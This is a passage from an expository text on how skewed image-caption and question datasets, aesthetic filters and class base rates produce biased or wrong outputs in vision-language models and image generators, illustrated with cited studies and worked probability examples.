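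Using a model to select data for the next model can also reinforce the skew. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes Self-Filtering, a method in which a model repeatedly helps choose its own training data. It warns that this tends to keep examples that agree with what the model has already learned, so the method mixes in other data to counteract the effect. It also raises the concern that minority views will suffer, but does not report measuring such a loss.

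CLIP scores can miss things that are obvious to people. In a test across several countries, *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) had image generators edit pictures in five steps. By the end, people's quality ratings had dropped by 44 percent on average, while the CLIP score had risen slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2. Overall, the two correlated only moderately (0.42). These were again generated pictures, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a high CLIP score without having someone look at the images.

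Other automatic scores don't necessarily do better. *FineVision* (2025), which presents an open collection for training vision-language models, reports that training only on examples a model had rated above a threshold generally worked no better than using all of them. It adds that these particular scores were poor filters and that other methods might work. It also cites a 2024 finding that keeping only English text raises scores on Western-centred tests but makes models worse at understanding other cultures, so a builder who looked only at those tests would conclude that the filter had helped.

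### Filtering by beauty

Some builders also want attractive pictures, especially for training image generators. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small model that takes CLIP's numbers for a picture and predicts how much people would like it on a scale from 1 to 10. About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 of those, or one in 1,900, reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality.

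Taylor and colleagues examined which images passed the filter. In the larger set, the most common sources were mainly shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Under the stricter threshold, sites where independent artists and photographers show their work became much more prominent. Pictures whose captions mentioned women were also more likely to pass than those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Captions don't always show who is in a picture, since people leave out what they take for granted.

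The researchers then ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures of objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more. These included 35 of the 2,289 pictures of European paintings, but none of the 6,191 from the African, ancient American and Oceanian department and none from the Egyptian or Islamic departments. The 60 from Asian art were all Japanese woodblock prints, 55 of them by two artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige.

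Taylor and colleagues see this as reflecting the tastes of Western art history. That is probably part of it, but the kind of object also matters a great deal. In the same figures, only 1 of 37,709 objects in European sculpture and decorative arts scored high, and none of the 30,011 in Greek and Roman art did. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of pots and statues wherever they come from. Flat pictures also had to be realistic to score high. On WikiArt, an online collection of mostly Western art, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, passed the threshold, compared with 1 of 762 by Picasso.

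These scores partly reflect who supplied the ratings. About 60 percent of the pictures used to train the predictor came from an English-language photography contest site, where members rated one another's entries between 2002 and 2012. Another 34 percent were AI-generated pictures that volunteers rated through a chat server. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87 percent of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining pictures. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor on his own and said he weighted the three sources by his "subjective taste".

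He was open about its limits and asked others to improve it. As of January 2026, LAION hadn't released a replacement, and researchers were still using the predictor to select training pictures and to judge the output of image generators. One person's tool became a standard because it was free and available, much as COCO's giraffes did.

*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), which applied aesthetic scores to 39 million LAION pictures, reports that the scores generally match human perception. Dull pictures crowded with text scored low, and professional-looking photographs and paintings scored high. That ranking may be fine for making posters, but a model that has to read a receipt or a bus timetable needs to train on the kind of picture that scores low.

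### Replacing the text

Re-LAION-Caption 19M also dealt with bad alt-text, but by giving LAION's pictures new, machine-written captions with a fixed structure. This can rescue a useful picture whose web page described it badly. Captioning every picture in the same way also removes some of the chance differences in who wrote descriptions and what they wrote.

However, it can't supply a picture that nobody posted or that a filter has thrown out, and it adds the captioning model's own mistakes to the data. If nobody checks a caption like Visual Chatbot's bird on a rock, the next model will learn from a picture of a stick labelled as a bird. A match filter might catch an error that obvious, but it would be less likely to catch one that fits the scene, such as a nonexistent giraffe among trees, especially if the filter and the captioning model had learned from similarly skewed pictures.

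## What do captions and questions leave out?

A caption can be accurate and still leave out most of what is in the picture. People write down what seems worth mentioning, and a model trained on their captions learns what to mention as well as what things are called. People who write questions about pictures tend to ask about what they can see. In the mid-2010s, this made the answers to some questions so predictable that a program could score well on them without using the picture.

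### Why people write about murder more than breathing

Reporting bias is easiest to see in text. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) examines programs designed to learn general facts from text on the assumption that a frequent statement is probably true. In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, though everyone breathes constantly and hardly anyone commits murder. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time".

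The ranking depends partly on the counting method. Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, extracted claims about people breathing more than twice as often as claims about people murdering, in part because it excluded any murder without a stated victim. But Knext still underrepresented some body parts. It extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

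Rare, dramatic events produce some of the largest distortions. According to figures Gordon and Van Durme cite, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet plane crashes appear in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Researchers give two reasons for these omissions. One comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose "maxim of quantity" holds that people say as much as the listener needs and no more. Listeners don't need to be told that a pencil is yellow or that a man has two legs, so people mention the blue pencil and the man with one leg. The other reason is that people talk about what interests them. "Brown hair" still appears in text more often than "red hair", but red hair is mentioned far more often than you would expect from the number of people who have it.

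Some unstated facts can be inferred from what people do say. Someone who complains that both their legs hurt implies that people normally have two, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that glasses usually break when dropped. But finding such sentences takes deliberate effort and can't be done by counting words.

### What is in the picture and what people mention

If a caption doesn't mention a bicycle, the photograph may not contain one, or the writer may have ignored it. This ambiguity makes it harder to learn from captioned photographs, even though a picture of a man shows his two legs whether or not anyone mentions them.

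*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared captions with thorough object labels for 73 kinds of object in COCO's pictures. The most neglected kind appeared in captions only about half as often as in the pictures, and for many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. Captions probably omit giraffes least often, because giraffes are large and unusual. A caption that doesn't mention a giraffe is therefore decent evidence that the picture has none, while a caption that doesn't mention a fork is very weak evidence that the picture has no fork.

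An ordinary classifier trained on captions learns to predict what people would mention. Misra and colleagues split that prediction into two parts, one for whether a thing is in the picture and one for whether people would bother to mention it:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned if present) × P(present) + P(mentioned if absent) × P(absent)

Suppose a model gives a 90 percent probability that there is a fork on a dinner table. Suppose also that people mention the fork in 40 percent of the pictures that contain one, and never mention one that isn't there. The probability of a mention is then 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percent. An ordinary classifier trained on people's captions would report 36 percent, which is suitable for writing a caption that sounds human but too low for someone who wants to know whether there is a fork.

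The training data contains only the mentions, so the model has to work out both whether an object is present and whether people would find it worth mentioning from the product of the two. For the first half of training, the researchers made the model treat "mentioned" and "present" as the same thing. They then let the two differ, using the rest of the picture to judge what people find worth mentioning. For instance, a fence at a soccer match is less worth mentioning than a fence between a person and a bear.

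The split improved detection somewhat. On a measure where 100 is perfect, the new model scored 66.8 at detecting the 73 kinds of object, compared with 63.7 for a similar model without the split. A model trained on the true object labels scored 76.3, so the split closed about a quarter of the gap between training on captions and training on true labels. On pictures from Flickr, the score roughly doubled, from 5.7 to 11.2, but the researchers could check those results only against users' own tags, so the gain is direct evidence of better tag prediction and only indirect evidence of better detection.

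### Questions from people who could see the answer

Researchers were also turning from captions to questions, partly because captions had proved too easy. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) points out that the caption "A giraffe is standing in grass next to a tree" fits most of COCO's giraffe pictures, so a model can produce it after recognising only the giraffe. A question about a particular detail should be harder to answer by recognising only the main object.

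In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected three questions about each of 204,721 COCO pictures, along with questions about 50,000 clipart scenes, for the first version of the VQA dataset. The question writers looked at each picture and had to "stump" an imaginary smart robot with a question any person could answer by looking. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model gets full marks for an answer if at least three of the ten gave it, and partial marks if only one or two did.

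The instructions asked for questions that nobody could answer without the picture, but the wording of many questions made the answer easy to guess. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that a program could score 87 percent on questions starting "Do you see a" by always answering "yes", without reading the rest of the question. This happens because people tend to ask about things they can see, which is called visual priming bias. Someone is more likely to ask whether a picture contains a clock tower when looking at one than when looking at a beach. The answer to questions starting "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98 percent of the time.

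When question writers can see the picture, their questions can also skew the answers towards "no". In the clipart scenes, Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions starting "are there leaves on", and a program that always answered "no" scored 98 percent on them. Plenty of the scenes had leafy trees, but people asked about leaves only when a tree had none. They behaved like Grice's speakers, who mention a pencil's colour if it is blue but not if it is yellow.

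Other kinds of question were predictable too. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41 percent of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" to 39 percent of those starting "How many". Two of something is easy to count, and a question writer is unlikely to ask "How many" when the answer is zero. Janelle Shane blamed the lack of such questions for Visual Chatbot's giraffes.

### Giving each question a second picture

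Solving this required balancing the answers to each question, because a model could still guess from a question's opening words even if the dataset had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall. For example, questions starting "Is the man standing" mostly had the answer "no", so they could offset the questions about clocks in the overall count.

Zhang and colleagues asked workers to change a clipart scene just enough to reverse the answer to a question. If the question was whether a cloud covered the sun, a worker could drag the sun into the open. Workers couldn't edit photographs this way, so for VQA v2, the second version of the dataset, Goyal and colleagues showed them the 24 COCO pictures most similar to the original. The worker had to pick one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen picture.

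Workers found no suitable picture for 22 percent of the questions. Some objects were too small to turn up in the similar pictures, and some answers hardly ever varied. A worker who needed a banana that wasn't yellow, for example, probably couldn't find one. In about 9 percent of cases, the new workers' most common answer still matched the old one. The finished dataset had about 1.1 million picture-question pairs, nearly twice as many as before, and was much more balanced, though not perfectly.

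The table gives the scores of two models and a program that always answers "yes". MCB won the 2016 competition on the original dataset. The question-only model never receives the picture.

| Trained on | Tested on | Always "yes" | Question only | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 27.4 | 48.2 | 60.4 |
| Original | Balanced | 24.0 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| Balanced, same size | Balanced | 24.0 | 41.5 | 56.1 |
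| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 24.0 | 43.0 | 59.1 |

MCB lost about 6 points when the test changed. Part of the drop could be because the balanced test is harder, since it contains pairs of similar pictures. But similar pictures can't affect the question-only model, and it lost about 7 points. So most of MCB's loss probably came from guesses that were right less often on the new test. MCB also lost the most on yes-or-no questions, where its score fell from 81.2 to 70.4.

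Training on balanced data recovered about 2 points with the same amount of data and another 3 with the full set. But the question-only model still scored 43, so many answers could still be predicted from the question alone. Another model, HieCoAtt, answered correctly for both pictures in 17.7 percent of pairs after balanced training, up from 13.5 percent, though it still gave both pictures the same answer in almost half the pairs.

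A later experiment raised more doubts about what a good VQA score means. In *On the Flip Side*, Grand, Szanto and colleagues (2018) trained a model to find the picture that a worker had chosen from the 24 pictures. It put the right picture in its top five 54.9 percent of the time with help from a trained VQA model, and 52.5 percent when the VQA model's values were random. Knowing how to answer the questions should have helped more. However, the researchers used a fairly weak VQA model to save memory, and more than one of the 24 pictures may have been a valid choice.

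### Hiding the picture from the questioner

Visual Dialog, the dataset behind Visual Chatbot, addressed the bias by showing the questioner only a caption. Das and colleagues had first tried showing a heavily blurred picture, but people asked about blobs, such as a pink patch in the bottom right corner.

Questioners who couldn't see the picture could easily ask about something that wasn't in it, so "yes" was no longer the safe guess. But they had read a caption written by someone who had seen the picture, which still primed their questions to some extent. They typically asked first about whatever the caption named, then about its parts, the setting and the weather, before exploring the rest of the scene.

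The caption also passed on its writer's reporting bias. If the writer hadn't thought a fork worth mentioning, the questioner could learn of it only by luck or by asking a general question.

Hiding the picture didn't make it essential to the models either. In one test, a model had to pick the person's actual answer from 100 candidates. One version of the model ranked that answer first 41.2 percent of the time using only the question, and adding the picture raised this to 43.3 percent, a surprisingly small gain. A perfect score was unrealistic because several candidates could be reasonable answers to the same question.

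### Why captions rarely count things or say "not"

By the 2020s, training sets had grown from thousands of captions to billions, and it seemed plausible that somebody somewhere would have mentioned nearly everything. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that this isn't enough, because a larger collection comes from people with the same habits. They expected captions to lack four kinds of information in particular:

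- Spatial: people write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because the position rarely matters and it isn't clear whose left is meant.
- Counting: "a group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats" and usually tells the reader enough.
- Negation: nobody describes a picture of a cat and a dog by adding that there are no parrots.
- Temporal: under a picture of a boy throwing a ball, "and after, the ball will fall" would be too obvious to write.

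All four follow from Grice's account of conversation, in which people try to be brief, relevant and clear, and to avoid claims they can't support. Relevance depends on the question a description is meant to answer. If the cat had just been adopted, a caption might well say where it was sitting. Someone captioning a stranger's photograph usually has no particular question in mind.

To test the prediction, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections for words such as "left of", "three", "not" and "before". They read 100 matches of each kind from each collection to see how many described the picture, since a text like "jeans under $25" contains "under" but doesn't describe where the jeans are. The table gives their estimates of the percentage of texts with each kind of information. LAION-2B is a collection of web pictures with their alt-text, and LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are open vision-language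 models.

| Training text | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO captions | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

These are rough figures. The search for negation covered only "not" and "n't", so it would have missed "a street with no cars", although the researchers did sample the data for wordings they had overlooked. Even so, the numbers are strikingly low. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent of LAION's captions, about 30 times the estimate for all the spatial phrases together.

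A model may learn little from a type of caption that makes up 0.1 percent of its training data, even if that is about two million captions out of two billion. Training reduces the average error, and mistakes on one caption in a thousand barely affect the average. "Black" is also easier to learn than "before", because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, while a scene before a game looks very different from one before an exam.

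Using a language model to write captions doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for LLaVA-1.5, with instructions to include counts and positions. It included them, but many were wrong. For example, it placed objects on the left that were on the right.

### More data did not close the gap

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing tests, one for each kind of information. The spatial test has 412 pictures, each showing two household objects, and the model chooses between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". The counting test has 507 pictures, each showing 2 to 10 of something. The negation test has 800 cropped pictures, each with four captions such as "a photo of a car that is not red", only one of which is true. In the temporal test, the model decides whether each of 200 pictures shows the moment before or after an event.

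| Percent correct | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, five sizes | 26.0–30.6 | 43.4–64.1 | 11.5–13.2 | 52.0–59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI's o1 (2024) | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP models, which are versions of CLIP trained on LAION data, did worse than random guessing on negation because they ignored the word "not". Such a model matches a picture of a red car with "a car that is not red", since "car" and "red" both fit the picture.

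To find out whether scale would help, the researchers tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion pictures. Spatial and temporal scores didn't improve with more computation. Negation improved very slightly, with errors still at about 87 percent. Counting improved more, but if the trend continued, matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such trends are only hypotheses and could break at much larger scales.

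They also tried a model whose training data included translated captions from other languages. It did worse than the English-only model on three of the four tests, and its counting score was 23.3, down from 43.4. They conclude that speakers of all languages leave these things out. That may be true, but one model's scores are indirect evidence for it. The counting test also used pictures from LAION, which may have favoured the English-only model.

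The link between training text and scores is less consistent among the models that answer in words. Molmo did much better than LLaVA-1.5 on the spatial test, although its text has a smaller share of spatial language. The researchers note that Molmo's data also includes object coordinates, which their word search didn't count. But the coordinates wouldn't obviously explain why Molmo also did better on the temporal test with half the share of temporal language. Both models build on language models that had already learned from ordinary text, where "before" and "after" are common, so their scores may not depend only on captions.

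The commercial models in the test all date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Several were already close to perfect on the spatial test, while the best score on negation was o1's 64.7. The models' training data is secret, so we can't tell from the results whether scale or better-chosen data made the difference. The counting test also starts at 2, so it can't detect a model reporting one giraffe where there are none.

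### Asking people for what they leave out

If people leave things out of captions because nobody asked for them, asking should help. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO pictures under four sets of instructions. With COCO's original instructions, which tell writers not to describe the past or future, 2 captions contained negation and 2 contained temporal language. With new instructions that asked for negation, temporal language, counting and spatial language, those numbers rose to 52 and 44. The number of captions with counting rose from 23 to 39, and the number with spatial language rose from 8 to 14.

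People supplied what the instructions named and little else. Those given Molmo's captioning instructions, which call for counts and positions, included even more of both than people given the new instructions, but only one of their captions contained temporal language. Asking for longer captions was not a substitute for naming what to include. When the researchers required at least 50 words, counting and spatial language roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or temporal language.

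Instructions also can't change what is in the pictures. Most of the counts people gave were "two", and when the researchers looked more closely, they found few pictures with more than two of anything.

Finally, to test whether a model would benefit, the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5-13B further training on about 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, to match the share their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4. The same amount of training on the usual mix, with 6.9 percent counting, raised it only to 50.7. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 pictures out of 507, so its exact size is uncertain.

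The extra counting examples came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions, rather than from captions written under the new instructions. The real test would be to train a model from the start on such captions, but Kamath and colleagues didn't have the resources to collect enough of them.

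## How does a skewed count become a wrong answer?

An image classifier's answer depends on the features it detects in the picture and on how often each class appeared in its training set. The class counts hardly matter when the picture is clear, but they can decide the answer when it is blurred or cluttered. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the error when the classes appear in different proportions in the training set and in the pictures people upload.

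### Bayes' rule in odds

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, so 0.25 / 1.25 gives 20 percent.

Bayes' rule for a giraffe in a picture, and for no giraffe, is:

P(giraffe | picture) = P(picture | giraffe) × P(giraffe) / P(picture)

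P(no giraffe | picture) = P(picture | no giraffe) × P(no giraffe) / P(picture)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(picture), which is hard to calculate, and leaves:

odds after seeing the picture = base-rate odds × strength of the evidence

The base-rate odds are the share of pictures with a giraffe divided by the share without one. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the picture's features are if a giraffe is there than if it isn't. That number might be a million for a sharp photograph of a giraffe's head and only two for a brown smudge.

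Training a classifier produces something close to this formula without anyone programming it in. Suppose that 100 training pictures look alike to the model and 57 of them contain a giraffe. The penalty used to train most classifiers is lowest, on average, when all 100 pictures get a score of 57 percent. The model therefore learns the training set's base rate along with what a giraffe looks like. Real scores are less exact, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that they are often overconfident.

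To work out what happens when the base rate changes, we need to assume that each class looks the same in training and in use, and that only the proportions differ. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) calls this label shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) makes the same assumption and warns that a classifier needs adapting after such a shift to stay close to its best performance.

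### Reporting a giraffe that isn't there

Giraffes are in 2.15 percent of COCO's training pictures, so their base-rate odds are 0.0215 / 0.9785, or about 0.022. Suppose a new picture shows a dappled tree trunk, and that this pattern is 60 times more likely in a picture with a giraffe than in one without. The odds then rise to 0.022 × 60, or 1.32, which is a probability of 57 percent, so "giraffe" becomes the better guess.

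If giraffes appear in only 1 of every 10,000 pictures that users upload, the base-rate odds are about 0.0001. The same trunk raises the odds to 0.006, so the correct probability of a giraffe is 0.6 percent.

Suppose the pattern appears in 60 percent of pictures with a giraffe and 1 percent of those without. If 100 of a million uploaded pictures contain a giraffe, the pattern will appear in 60 of them and in 9,999 of the other 999,900. A model that answers "giraffe" whenever the pattern appears will be right 60 times and wrong 9,999 times.

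The 57 percent is correct for the training set, where 57 percent of the pictures with this pattern do contain a giraffe. Testing the model on more pictures from the same collection wouldn't reveal a problem, because the base rate would be the same.

"Giraffe" is the better guess only when the evidence outweighs the base rate. With COCO's proportions, a strength of 46 is enough, but with the users' proportions it takes about 10,000. The model goes wrong on pictures whose strength falls between those two numbers. A sharp photograph with a strength of a million gets the same answer either way, because the probability of a giraffe is 99.995 percent with COCO's base rate and 99 percent with the users'.

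The assumption that classes look the same also applies to pictures without giraffes, and it probably fails most often there. If users photograph more woodland than COCO's photographers did, dappled trunks will be more common in their giraffe-free pictures. If the trunks are three times as common, their strength as evidence of a giraffe falls from 60 to 20, and the correct probability of a giraffe falls from 0.6 to 0.2 percent. The model would then be wrong about both the strength of this evidence and the base rate.

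### Missing a squirrel that is

Now suppose a class has too few training pictures. Squirrels appear in 0.1 percent of the training set, but in 5 percent of the visitor photographs that a city park runs through the model. One photograph shows a grey blur on a branch, which is again 60 times as likely when a squirrel is there as when there isn't one.

The training odds are about 0.001, and multiplying by 60 gives the model odds of 0.06, or a probability of 5.7 percent. The park's odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 60 gives odds of 3.16, or a probability of 76 percent. The model therefore reports no squirrel in a picture that probably has one. In 10,000 park photographs with the same rates as before, such a blur would appear in 300 of the 500 pictures with a squirrel, and the model would miss all 300 if it had no other evidence.

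Over-sampling a class therefore causes false alarms, and under-sampling it causes misses. According to *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), if nobody corrects for a changed class distribution, a classifier gets better at classifying examples of the over-sampled class, but its overall accuracy almost always falls.

### Having to name something

A plain classifier can't answer "none of these", because it converts its scores for the classes into percentages that add up to 100, usually with a formula called softmax:

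percentage for a class = 100 × e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all classes)

The percentages depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture of bare rocks scores of −7 for "giraffe", −9 for "bird" and −10 for "sheep". These scores become 84, 11 and 4 percent. Scores of 7, 5 and 4 would produce the same percentages, so a user who sees only the percentages can't tell whether "giraffe" is a good match or the best of three bad ones.

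In terms of Bayes' rule, "none of these" has a base rate of zero, so no amount of evidence can make it more probable. If the picture offers no useful evidence for any class, the model has only the base rates to go on and picks the most common class in the training set.

Models that recognise activities can have the same restriction. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used a model that had to assign each picture exactly one activity from a list, even if the picture showed none of them.

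One solution is to give each class its own yes-or-no decision, so that the model can answer "no" to all of them. Another is to add an "empty" class for pictures that contain none of the objects, but the model also learns a base rate for that class from its training data. About 0.9 percent of COCO's labelled pictures have no marked object. Suppose 20 percent of users' pictures are empty, and a certain kind of photograph of rocks is 20 times as common among empty pictures as among the rest. The right probability that such a photograph is empty is 83 percent, but a model with COCO's base rate would give 15 percent because its training data under-samples empty pictures.

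### How 67 percent becomes 100 percent

The simplest cause of bias amplification is that a model gives only its top answer.

Suppose that 67 percent of the people cooking in a training set are women, and a model has to label the cook in a blurred picture as a man or a woman. If the picture gives no clue, a well-trained model gives a 67 percent probability that the cook is a woman, which matches its training data. But if it labels 100 such pictures and always gives the most probable answer, it reports 100 women.

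If 67 percent of the people are women, a model could preserve that proportion by answering "woman" at random 67 percent of the time. It would then be right in 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33 of cases, or 56 percent. Always answering "woman" would be right in 67 percent, so anyone who judges the model by its accuracy will prefer the version that amplifies the skew.

Zhao and colleagues found a rise of this kind in imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with an activity and who or what takes part in it. Women made up 67 percent of the people cooking in the training set and 84 percent in the model's predictions for new pictures. A model that got every clear picture right and answered "woman" for every unclear one would produce that rise if about half the pictures were unclear. This is only an illustration, but the actual model was often wrong, scoring 24 percent on the standard measure, which requires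 both the right activity and the right participant.

Other activities changed even more. Men's share of people "serving" fell from 40 percent in the training set to 12 percent in the predictions, while their share of those "tuning" something rose from 88 to 100 percent. But fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, and the average increase in skew across all 212 was 5 percentage points. Among 66 kinds of object in COCO, about two-thirds showed amplification, and the average increase across all 66 was 3.6 points.

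### What later measurements changed

The 84 percent figure doesn't show which mistake the model made. It could have labeled men as women when they were cooking, or it could have labeled women as cooking when they were doing something else. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) separated the two mistakes by comparing predictions with the true labels.

In a reanalysis of the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released, men were in 70 percent of the training pictures with a keyboard, but the model's predictions put them in 83 percent. The excess arose because the model answered "man" too often when a picture contained a keyboard. In pictures of men, it reported keyboards too rarely. To fix the error, an engineer would need to change how the model recognises gender rather than how it recognises keyboards.

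They also found that the original measure could get the direction of a bias wrong. Men are in 56 percent of COCO's pictures with an oven, so the measure treated ovens as linked to men. But COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women, so if ovens were linked to neither, men would be in far more than 56 percent of those pictures. Ovens are therefore linked to women, and when the model exaggerated that link, the measure counted it as a reduction in bias.

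The model answered "man" for 75.6 percent of the pictures, though only 71.2 percent showed one. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the score required for the model to answer "man" so that the two shares matched, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Most of the average amplification on COCO therefore seems to have come from a general tendency to answer "man", not from many separate stereotypes about objects. A near-zero average on this measure can still hide errors in both directions, as the oven example shows.

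Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took small pictures of clothes, animals and other things, and randomly assigned each original class to a "positive" or "negative" group. They then inverted the colours of some pictures. By inverting more pictures in the negative group than in the positive group, they could make the link between inversion and group as strong or as weak as they liked, although inversion had nothing to do with what the pictures showed.

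The models amplified the link only when it was partial, since there was nothing to amplify without a link and no room to amplify a perfect one. Amplification occurred mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class. It was then strong early in training, whereas models reduced the bias at that stage if the class was easier to recognise. This fits the cooking example, since a model that can easily recognise a woman but not the activity will rely on the link between the two.

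Amplification was lowest in models of medium capacity and higher in both smaller and larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a weak model depends on whatever is easy to recognise, while a powerful one can learn both the class and the link, and use the link to become more confident. Very small and very large training sets both seemed to produce less amplification, so collecting more data may reduce it, even though the base rate stays wrong.

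The same arithmetic applies outside image recognition. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automatic marking of English learners' work, splits amplification into false alarms and misses. The gap between the groups widens when the model gives more undeserved high scores to the larger group and misses more of the high scores that the smaller group deserves.

### Image generators

An image generator can vary its output instead of always giving the most likely answer. If it had learned a collection of faces perfectly, women would appear in its pictures about as often as they do in the collection. Amplification in generators therefore needs another explanation.

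In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that is 58.3 percent female. Diffusion models gradually turn random noise into a picture, and the researchers generated 10,000 pictures with each one. A model with two encoding blocks, the stages that condense a picture into a more abstract form, produced 59.7 percent female faces, while a model with six blocks produced 71.2 percent. A larger two-block model, with nearly as many adjustable values as the six-block model, produced 59.2 percent, so the difference seems to come from depth rather than size.

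One proposed explanation is that a deeper model blends more training examples together, and the result tends to follow the majority, as in a vote. A face picked at random from CelebA is a woman's 58 percent of the time, but in a random group of nine, women outnumber men about 70 percent of the time. The pattern also appeared in generators trained on handwritten sixes and nines, but these were small models, so it may not hold for commercial ones.

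The settings used to run a model can also change how skewed its output is. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept the trained model fixed and changed only how they ran it. One setting, guidance, controls how closely the generator follows the requested class or prompt. In their tests on digits and faces, weak guidance could make the output less lopsided than the training data, and strong guidance could make it more lopsided. They also asked Stable Diffusion for "a portrait photo of a lawyer". Between 94.9 and 98.7 percent of the pictures matched the stereotype of a male lawyer, depending on how many steps the model took to produce each one.

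Those percentages don't show that Stable Diffusion amplified anything, because Roos and colleagues didn't measure the share of men among lawyers in its training data. They warn that comparing a generator's output with real-world statistics, as people often do, can't show whether the model amplified a skew or copied it from its training data. They also describe earlier work by Seshadri and colleagues, who found that much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion came from comparing detailed training captions with short prompts that left out gender, though some remained after they allowed for this.

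Reporting bias could create a mismatch between the pictures a generator is trained on and the pictures it produces. If people write "female lawyer" for a woman but just "lawyer" for a man, the pictures captioned just "lawyer" will be mostly of men, even in a collection with equal numbers of each. A generator given the short prompt "lawyer" would then produce mostly pictures of men.

### Learning from richer captions

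People leave details out of captions, so some researchers have a model write longer ones. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) compared COCO's human captions with captions for the same pictures from three enrichment methods, ShareGPT4V, FuseCap and CapsFusion. They also trained the same captioning model on each set and had it describe new pictures.

ShareGPT4V's longer captions mentioned 62 percent of the objects in the pictures, compared with 43 percent for the human captions. But about a fifth of the ShareGPT4V captions also mentioned an object that wasn't there.

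The first two columns of the table show the percentage of captions with at least one such phantom object. The last two compare pictures of men with pictures of women. They show the difference, in percentage points, in how often captions mention the objects that are present, averaged over kinds of object.

| Captions used for training | Phantom objects, training captions | Phantom objects, model's captions | Gender gap, training captions | Gender gap, model's captions |
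|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (COCO) | 0 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| CapsFusion | 3.5 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| FuseCap | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 20.7 | 21.5 | 24.9 | 30.5 |

Every model produced captions with more phantom objects and a wider gender gap than the captions it had learned from. For the enriched captions, Hirota and colleagues reported average increases of 30.9 percent in gender bias and 59.5 percent in hallucination.

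For phantom objects, the table doesn't support the idea that richer captions cause the amplification, though those averages suggest it. The model trained on human captions had the largest rise in percentage points. Enriched captions led to more errors mainly because they contained more to begin with. The case against richer captions is stronger for the gender gap, which rose much more with FuseCap and ShareGPT4V than with human captions.

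LIC, which estimates how stereotyped captions are compared with human ones, improved in one case, falling from 17.4 in ShareGPT4V's captions to 14.3 in those of the model trained on them, but it rose for the other two methods. LIC may not be very reliable. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) cites earlier work which found that its results can change with the program used to turn sentences into numbers.

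### When a model's output becomes training data

If people keep training each new model on the output of the last one, rare things can disappear altogether.

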